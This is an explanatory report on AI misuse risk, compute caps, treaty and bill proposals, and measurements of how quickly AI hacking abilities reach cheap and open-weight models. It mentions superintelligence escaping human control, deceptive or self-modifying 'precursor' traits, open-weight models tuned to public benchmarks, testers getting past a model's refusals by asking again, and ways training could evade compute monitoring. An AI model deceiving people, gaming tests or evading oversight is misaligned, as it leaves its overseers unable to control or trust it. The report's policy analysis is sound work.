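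Buterin accepts that his categories have blurry boundaries, but he compares "defensive" to "freedom", a word that people argue over and still find useful. That reply helps only if enough technologies are clearly on one side. Some are, such as air filters, which remove viruses and are of almost no use to a terrorist. Sandberg therefore advises funders to prefer tools that act directly on the problem and to be wary of general-purpose ones, whose effects are mixed and unpredictable. For dual-use tools, who gets access first matters more than the order of invention. Such tools can still help if defenders get them first, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview.

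It is often hard to foresee whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. A grant committee choosing which defensive technologies to fund can make similar mistakes.

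Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their approach depends on anticipating a technology's impact and changing its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg says anticipation should be easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as with research that deliberately makes a pathogen spread more easily. It should also be easier when a technology improves in small, steady steps and spreads slowly, because people can project today's misuse forward and have time to watch. This second condition fits AI-written scams better than a sudden jump in hacking skill like that of GLM-5.3. Sandberg also notes that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree on what would make it safer.

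### Defenses that no one has reason to buy

A public good benefits people who didn't pay for it. If a railway company cleans the air in its stations, passengers infect fewer of their neighbors, but the neighbors pay the company nothing. Companies therefore buy less protection than society needs. Buterin prefers open-source defenses, which worsen this problem because a company can hardly charge for something that anyone may copy.

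Vitalik Buterin has spent years designing ways to fund public goods. His recent proposal, deep funding, is designed around people's difficulty in judging absolute value. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Deep funding instead asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to some result, and by how much. Competing AI models estimate the answers for the remaining pairs, and the mechanism favors the models that agree best with the jurors. This could direct money to obscure but essential software, though someone still has to provide the money.

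Liability does not depend on donors, because it gives the owners of vulnerable systems a selfish reason to protect them. The cost would fall hardest on organizations that cannot afford good security, so small hospitals, for example, might need subsidies as well as the threat of lawsuits.

### When AI speeds up everything

Buterin's optimism rests partly on environmental history, in which one generation of technology caused a problem and the next solved it. His examples include London's smog and the damage to the ozone layer, which people fixed after years of harm. An engineered pandemic might not leave years to respond, and general progress in AI could shorten any warning.

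At first sight faster research should not matter if it helps attack and defense equally. But installing a defense takes time that research cannot compress so easily. Suppose that at today's pace a threat is *T* years away, that developing the defense takes *R* years, and that installing it takes another *L*. If AI makes all research *k* times faster but leaves installation unchanged, the defense is in time only if

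*L* ≤ (*T* − *R*)/*k*.

Suppose that at today's pace of research, an attack will become possible in ten years, and a defense will take six years to develop and two to install. The defense is then ready two years early. If all research doubles in speed but installation still takes two years, the defense is ready just in time, and if research becomes four times faster, it is a year late. Speeding up all research equally therefore favors the attacker whenever defenders need longer to install their tools than attackers need to use theirs.

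Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it would shorten the dangerous period between the first self-copying machines and adequate defenses. AI could shorten *L* too, for example by writing and testing software fixes. Whether defenders' AI can keep up with attackers' is an empirical question, but defenders can work on some defenses before it is answered. Vaccines, air filters and screening of DNA orders already exist in some form, so their *R* is small and defenders can start on *L* now.

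## The case for restricting computing power until defenses are ready

Some threats have no good defense yet, and nobody knows whether research will produce one in time, or at all. Some researchers and politicians therefore want to slow AI development, mainly by limiting the compute available for it, until the world is better protected.

### When the weapon is cheap and the defense is not

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck. Humanity could not put a black ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

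Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, but Bostrom imagines that glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, some of the researchers forced out of the field would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method themselves. Police could have confiscated batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

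Falling costs matter because they let more people build such a weapon, and a single one of them is enough for an attack. Suppose each person able to build one has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.1%. With a million it is 63%, and with ten million an attack is practically certain.

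An affordable defense would remove the danger however many people had the weapon. Bostrom therefore describes a vulnerability as a period that opens with the dangerous discovery and closes when protection becomes reasonably cheap, or when people lose the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and the only way to reduce the danger is to delay the attack or keep the weapon from those who would use it.

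Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He concludes that a general remedy would require real-time surveillance of people everywhere, which in some scenarios would have to begin before the dangerous technology was invented. Narrower measures, such as limits on compute, would protect against some technologies that could devastate civilization.

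The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving toward easy nukes. He has seen no data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. The hacking results of 2026 answer part of his objection by showing that a small actor can now buy abilities it could not buy before, but they don't show that actual damage is rising.

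### Why the proposals target compute

Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute to build a model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and people can carry their skills across borders. Chips are physical, so a government can block their sale or shipment, and officials can count them. A chip performs a known number of operations per second, so an inspector who knows how many chips a developer had, and for how long, can calculate the largest training run it could have completed.

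Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate which clusters a government could find, measuring their size in H100s, an AI chip designed by Nvidia. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Clusters of more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because they use so much space and electricity, and intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of around 10,000. The researchers are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to detect.

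Few companies make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three firms dominate the market for the memory these chips use. Chip production is therefore a chokepoint that anyone who wants a large cluster cannot easily avoid, although China's growing domestic chip industry weakens it.

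Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting computing power instead.

### Keeping chips and models from rogue actors

The nonproliferation plan that Toner criticized comes from an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. They take the controls on uranium and chemical weapons as their model and propose three levers:

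- Compute security means knowing where high-end chips are and stopping smugglers. Governments would track shipments and inventories, and chips could report their own location.
- Information security means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
- AI security means that companies detect and block malicious use of their models, as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

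The plan restricts who has powerful AI but sets no limit on how powerful it becomes. Hendrycks and colleagues even urge states to build more chip factories at home. They rely instead on deterrence between the great powers. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would have to expect rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centers.

Chip controls make it harder for a small actor to train its own model, information security makes it harder to steal one, and AI security makes it harder to misuse one as a customer. A developer that publishes its model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, bypasses all three. The approach of Hendrycks and colleagues therefore gives defenders more time only while every developer near the frontier, in China as well as the United States, keeps its best models private. They recognize that open-weight models increase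 the risk.

### A treaty that caps training

The MIRI draft goes much further and would stop AI from becoming more capable in general. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that a superintelligent system would escape human control and cause human extinction, but they expect a halt to reduce misuse as well. They do not rely on defenses alone because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always be much cheaper than protection against them. Even where defense eventually wins, as it might in software, AI will probably be able to attack critical systems before anyone has finished hardening them.

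The United States and China would lead a coalition that sets limits on the total operations in each training run. The last column below shows how long a run at each limit would take on 16 H100s, the most that people could keep without monitoring under the draft.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
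| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

The times follow from the paper's assumption that each chip sustains about 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, sixteen chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and reach 10²² in about a week.

The ceiling would prohibit training an equivalent of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative figure because better methods produce more capable models from the same compute. They call all their numbers guesses for negotiators to revise.

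Any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move or register them, though private owners could keep the chips. Developers would hand over the code and data for any training run in the monitored range, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Companies could keep running existing AI services. Inspectors could allow this while preventing training by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running those services does.

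A cap on compute alone would weaken every year, which is Toner's objection to long-term nonproliferation. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold by itself, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered clusters and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff in total, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

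Their precedents include a US law that made nuclear weapons data secret by default and the export rules that held back private encryption until 1996. They say that a precedent proves only that governments can adopt a measure, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Kapoor and Narayanan use the encryption rules as a warning against restricting AI.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a different response to better algorithms. Chips would report their use to an international agency, which could lower the compute limit as methods improve. This would avoid policing ideas, but the agency would have to monitor more and more harmless developers.

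### What a cap would miss

A group that wanted to evade the treaty could spread training over several small sites. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a fast connection or work together on one job, but officials would first have to find the sites, and clusters below 100 chips are the hardest to find.

Restrictions on computing power are particularly weak against further training of an existing model. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skill through post-training alone. If a similar gain takes less than 10²³ operations, a group with 16 chips could achieve it in about ten weeks. Doing this without approval would be illegal, but few people would notice.

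A treaty cannot recall a published model, and Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using released weights. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. GLM-5.3 needs about 750, so the cluster could legally run the whole model. A cap on computing power could delay the next dangerous capability, but defenders would still have to adapt to what GLM-5.3 can already do.

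The paper also warns that limits on training will no longer be enough once running existing AI can do great harm or substantially automate AI research. Governments would then have to control how people use models, which is more invasive and harder to verify. In 2025 the paper judged that AI had not clearly reached that point. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A treaty negotiated now would probably need controls on use from the start.

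### What would end the restrictions

Bostrom's argument implies that limits on computing power could end when protection becomes affordable. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues instead suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI reliably pursue human goals, and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also include strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project among their conditions. They expect this could take decades. Their conditions do not include any particular defense, such as a vaccine stockpile or a standard for hospital networks.

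A cap meant to give defenders time would need measurable conditions for lifting it. For hacking, the condition might be that 90% of hospitals and water companies install urgent fixes within a set number of days. For engineered pathogens, it might be that nearly all DNA suppliers screen their orders and that essential workers have protective masks. If defending against some threat proves impossible, governments would never meet its condition and would have to choose openly between keeping the cap permanently and accepting the danger.

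Somebody must also decide when the conditions are met. The draft gives that power to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and can act only by consensus. Either government could therefore keep the limits in force indefinitely by refusing to loosen them. If the treaty instead expired after five years unless both governments renewed it, either could end the limits by declining to renew. The draft's rule suits people who mainly fear lifting the limits too early, while an expiry date suits people who mainly fear that the limits will become permanent.

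Permanent restrictions would also concentrate power. The same two governments would control which models anyone could train and would track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse this power. They reply that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That reply is strong only if superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who wants a cap just to give hospitals time to fix their software has to weigh the surveillance against the hacking it would prevent. Under the draft, military data centers would still have to show compliance but could receive less intrusive inspections, so Buterin's worry that governments would exempt their own militaries applies most strongly there.

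A cap might instead fail suddenly, because companies would still own enormous clusters for running existing models. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s would pass the cap of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days. If one government withdrew, others would have reason to rush as well, and defenders could face several new capabilities at once.

The draft therefore allows limits on chip production and keeps the chips in known places, where other states could disable them. It calls for sanctions first and for sabotage or military strikes only as a last resort, though a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centers could start a far worse conflict. Destroying all AI chips would lengthen the warning time to perhaps a decade or more, but the draft rejects this because it would also end useful services. Governments could plan to lift the limits gradually, for example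 by raising the ceiling tenfold a year and stopping if defenders fell behind.

### Bills and talks in late 2026

The most ambitious proposal in the United States is the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is operating and has set rules for reviewing models. The pause could therefore end before hospitals and power companies have their defenses ready.

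The sponsors define the banned systems by ability, which developers cannot confidently predict before training. The bill also covers "precursor" traits, which include the capacity to help design biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, current models already have one trait, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If so, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use.

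The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares some of the bill's aims but opposes it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but rejects a permanent ban by one country. Scher and colleagues also worry about acting alone, because they think a pause by the United States might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

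Congress is unlikely to pass the bill soon because the Republican majority has struggled to agree even on milder rules (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In November Casar suggested a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) and hoped for some Republican support. An earlier bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of new AI data centers. Its sponsors also want to buy time, in this case to put federal safeguards in place (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). That bill would slow the growth of compute but would not restrict what existing clusters can train.

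The superintelligence bill appeared while Chinese President Xi Jinping was on a state visit to Washington. Sanders urged President Trump to agree with Xi on limits to AI, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a deal on basic inspections. Roll Call reports that Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race the United States was winning.

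The two governments have since agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in September. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). None of these announcements limits anyone's compute. The incident channel resembles the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues would start with, but the full agreement they propose would require each government to admit the other's inspectors to its data centers.

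## How fast a dangerous capability becomes cheap

All three strategies depend on how long a dangerous capability stays expensive. That time differs between an actor who trains a model and one who waits for an open-weight model, so researchers have measured four quantities: the cost of training a model to a given level of capability, the price of running a model at that level, the delay until an open-weight model matches a closed one, and the delay until a model can run on consumer hardware.

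### The cost of training

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training and distillation, which both help a developer catch up with a rival.

The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* covers 2023 to 2025 and includes these later gains. It groups models by their average score on ten widely used benchmarks and measures how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach each score fell. The median across the score levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

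Estimates at single score levels ranged from a twofold to an almost 30,000-fold fall per year, so neither number is precise. The author settled on 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 200-fold. A commenter objected that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to running. Even so, the commenter agreed that threefold was too low and expected roughly a 13-fold fall in the year to September 2026. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues got a median of about tenfold from a similar calculation but considered the method unreliable.

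The estimated drop in compute also depends on the starting model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general ability and used about 1/86 of the training compute. Kimi K2.5 used about 1/11 of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored a little higher than both. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The larger ratio probably reflects xAI's heavy use of compute as much as the pace of improvement in methods.

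If costs fell 20-fold a year, a small actor with $100,000 would wait about three years to train a model that first cost $1 billion, rather than the 8.4 years given earlier. At the ends of the author's range, the wait is 1.7 or 13 years.

### Which developers gain most from better algorithms

A small actor may not get the full benefit of these improvements. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. It measures each by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute a developer would need to get the same result without the advance.

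A research team tested several techniques on small language models. Three that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Compute-dependent techniques made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline as the model grew. From published results, the team estimated that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain in large models. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

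That percentage is a rough judgment, and the experiments covered only pretraining on models far smaller than commercial ones, but they still give a reason to doubt that someone with a few rented chips would see costs fall 20-fold a year. Medium-sized companies are in a better position. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for the comparable Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's most valuable techniques were compute-dependent, and it had enough chips to use them. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, its final training run would cost $5.6 million, which is too much for most criminals but not for a company that intends to publish the result.

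### The price of running a model

The price of running AI models has fallen quickly too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token for equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate varies widely with the level of performance, and Epoch's estimates for three levels were 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold a year.

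The price per token can mislead because newer models often use many more tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperforms the company's older and larger Qwen2.5-72B and costs about as much per token, but it uses so many more tokens that each answer costs more. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the cost of completing a whole benchmark with frontier models fell five- to tenfold a year at a given level of performance. That range is a better guide than the price per token to what a finished job will cost an attacker.

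The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared prices for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI paired each open-weight model with an older Anthropic model that did about as well on short hacking tasks.

| Open-weight model | Closed model | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $6.12 | $15.17 |
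| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The open-weight models were about 2.5 and 45 times cheaper. The comparison counts only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so it leaves out the hardest ones. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other companies, whose charges may differ. Anthropic's price presumably includes a profit margin.

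DeepSeek V4-Pro is less of a bargain for longer attacks. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated company network cost an estimated $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for either Anthropic model. But DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier when Anthropic released it seven months earlier.

As a model gets cheaper to run, it also becomes more capable, because its user can afford to let it work longer. Lyptus Research measured the difficulty of hacking tasks by how long they take a person. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, raising the budget of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens lengthened the tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, eight million more tokens would cost about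 $4.

### The delay until an open-weight model catches up

Researchers have measured this delay several times since late 2025, with results from three to ten months.

| Ability | Measured by | Models or period | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Hacking | AISI | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
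| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking | Lyptus Research | 2026 | 5.7 |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Open-weight models seem to be further behind on hacking than on general ability, but much of the difference comes from how researchers measured the delay. Epoch measures general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For every day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not clearly ahead of it. Because the scores are uncertain, an open-weight model counted as level if it beat the closed frontier in at least 5% of random resamplings of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the 2026 delay grew from four months to six.

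Open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of eight points in early 2026. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. At that pace, an eight-point gap amounts to about seven months, which is close to the delays for hacking.

AISI measured the delay before an open-weight model catches up by counting from the release date of a closed model with similar ability. Suppose a closed model comes out in February, a better one replaces it at the frontier in April, and an open-weight model matches the February model in June. AISI's method gives a delay of four months. Counting from April, when the February model stopped being the best, gives two months.

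The lag also varies with task length. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On it, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

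In April 2026, AISI observed some of its largest jumps in the hacking ability of frontier models, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its results do not show whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Epoch's October figure comes after those jumps and uses a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that open-weight developers slowed down after July.

Some errors make the delay between closed and open-weight models look shorter than it is. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models*, METR rated a November 2025 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on par on long tasks with Anthropic's Claude 3.7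 Sonnet, which was more than eight months old by then. However, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

The delay for hacking ranges from roughly four months for brief tasks to seven months for sustained attacks. In September 2026, Epoch found a delay of about seven months for spatial reasoning, which it tested using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

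### The delay until a model fits on a home computer

In August 2025, Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, according to an excerpt of their text preserved on the Longterm Wiki. Their card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and could hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters. They compared models using two tests of expert and academic knowledge, a combined index, and a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. They warned that developers often tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer.

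This study measured general ability, so its results may not carry over to hacking. If they did, a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview would fit on a gaming card between October 2026 and April 2027. That model would have to be much smaller than GLM-5.3, which has about 19 times as many parameters as the card could hold. GLM-5.2's longer delay on sustained attacks is another reason to expect small models to take longer.

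Most attackers do not need to run a model at home, because they can rent a server. Home use matters more for enforcement, because a government can require hosting companies to check their customers, as banks do, but has no similar way to supervise millions of gaming computers.

### Will small budgets catch up for good?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that models trained on small budgets will approach the best ones. It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. For both developers, better chips increase the compute each dollar buys 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8-fold more effective a year (an estimate from Ho and colleagues). Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the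 large one.

The researchers measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Part of the loss is unavoidable, and the rest falls as a power of compute. After *t* years the two developers therefore differ by

Δ*L* = *A*[(3.9ᵗ*C*₀)⁻ᵅ − (14ᵗ*C*₀)⁻ᵅ],

where *C*₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, *A* is a constant and *α* is 0.155. Both terms shrink toward zero, so the difference must eventually vanish. With these numbers it grows for about 3.3 years and then declines. After ten years the large developer spends about 340,000 times as much as the small one, but the difference in loss has fallen to less than half its peak.

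The convergence is slow, and about 6% of the peak difference remains after 20 years. With an older estimate of *α*, the peak comes at about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only run models to catch up much sooner. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford a model ten times as large, which corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute. Their market data support this for cheap commercial models, which were closing in on the best ones. A comparison by number of parameters was inconclusive, with some signs of a constant or growing gap.

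*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by some of the same researchers, limits the prediction. It proves that two developers converge on any measure that has a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, they converge only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The difference is visible in chess, where a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion. More computing power therefore hardly improves a program's chance of beating a human, but it can still make one program stronger than another.

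Fogelson and colleagues apply this to misuse. Once a model can reliably reproduce a software flaw or automate a phishing campaign, most of the harm from that ability may already be possible, and such abilities will probably spread to small developers. But there is no obvious limit to how many targets someone can attack, how fast they can attack, or how well they can outwit active defenders, so a richer actor may keep an advantage in these areas.

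In 2025, Epoch AI made the opposing case that the performance effect encourages companies to spend more on compute as algorithms improve. Spending since then fits this argument. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

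These rates are close to the 3.6-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, so they do not refute the forecast. Secrecy is a more serious problem, because costs fall more slowly for everyone else if leading companies keep their best methods to themselves. Fogelson and colleagues reply that convergence then takes longer but still happens, as long as some progress is shared. For a society preparing for a particular attack, the extra time could matter more than the eventual convergence.

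### AI systems that improve algorithms

AI now does part of the research that makes AI cheaper, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to this work. Costs could therefore fall faster than any past trend suggests. How much faster depends partly on whether AI researchers can find important improvements without large experiments.

Josephson thinks that the need for compute will hold outsiders back, because the most valuable past advances showed their worth only at scale. Epoch's review of 2025 supports him, since it found that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, replies that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms kept improving even though few groups could afford the largest runs. Josephson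 answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outsiders have.

If Josephson is right, the gains from automated research will appear first inside the richest companies. Those gains could still spread quickly through distillation. AI might also find more techniques that work at any scale, and small developers would get the full benefit of those.

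When progress is faster, a delay of a few months leaves a larger capability gap. Before September 2024, the frontier rose by about six points a year on Epoch's index, so a four-month delay amounted to two points. At 14 points a year, the same delay is almost five points. Defenders with early access to the best closed models then have a larger advantage over attackers with open-weight ones, but no more time to use it.

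### What the delays say about real danger

GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's hacking index was six to seven months behind, but it could build complete attacks less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A model can reach a dangerous threshold while its average score is still well behind, so defenders who plan around the average delay may have less time than they expect to prepare for a particular ability.

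Weak safeguards on open-weight models can shorten the effective delay further. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, but refused none of the harmful ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. A criminal may find a weaker model that always complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses and whose developer can close the account.

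Other evidence suggests that benchmarks exaggerate what a model can do in practice. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders responding to attacks and no penalty for setting off alarms. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the top two on its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These delays are even less informative about biological threats, because AISI's results apply only to hacking.

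In June 2026, without waiting for better measurements, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that powerful hacking tools can no longer be kept to well-meaning users.

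A hospital or software company cannot know whether the next delay will be four months or ten. If it plans for ten and the delay is four, it could be exposed for six months, whereas planning for four when the delay is ten only means paying for protection earlier than necessary. For hacking, it is therefore safer to plan for the short end of the range.

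## What defenders achieved with a head start in software security

In 2026, Anthropic gave some defenders several months to prepare through Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Other defenders had only weaker models until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August. This difference in access created a natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because Anthropic chose the participants and most of the ones it named are very large American companies.

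### Who had the model and for how long

About 50 organizations had access to the model in April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system. Anthropic offered credits for using the model, worth up to $100 million, and pledged another $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organizations in over 15 countries without naming them (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Chinese and Russian companies could not take part because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

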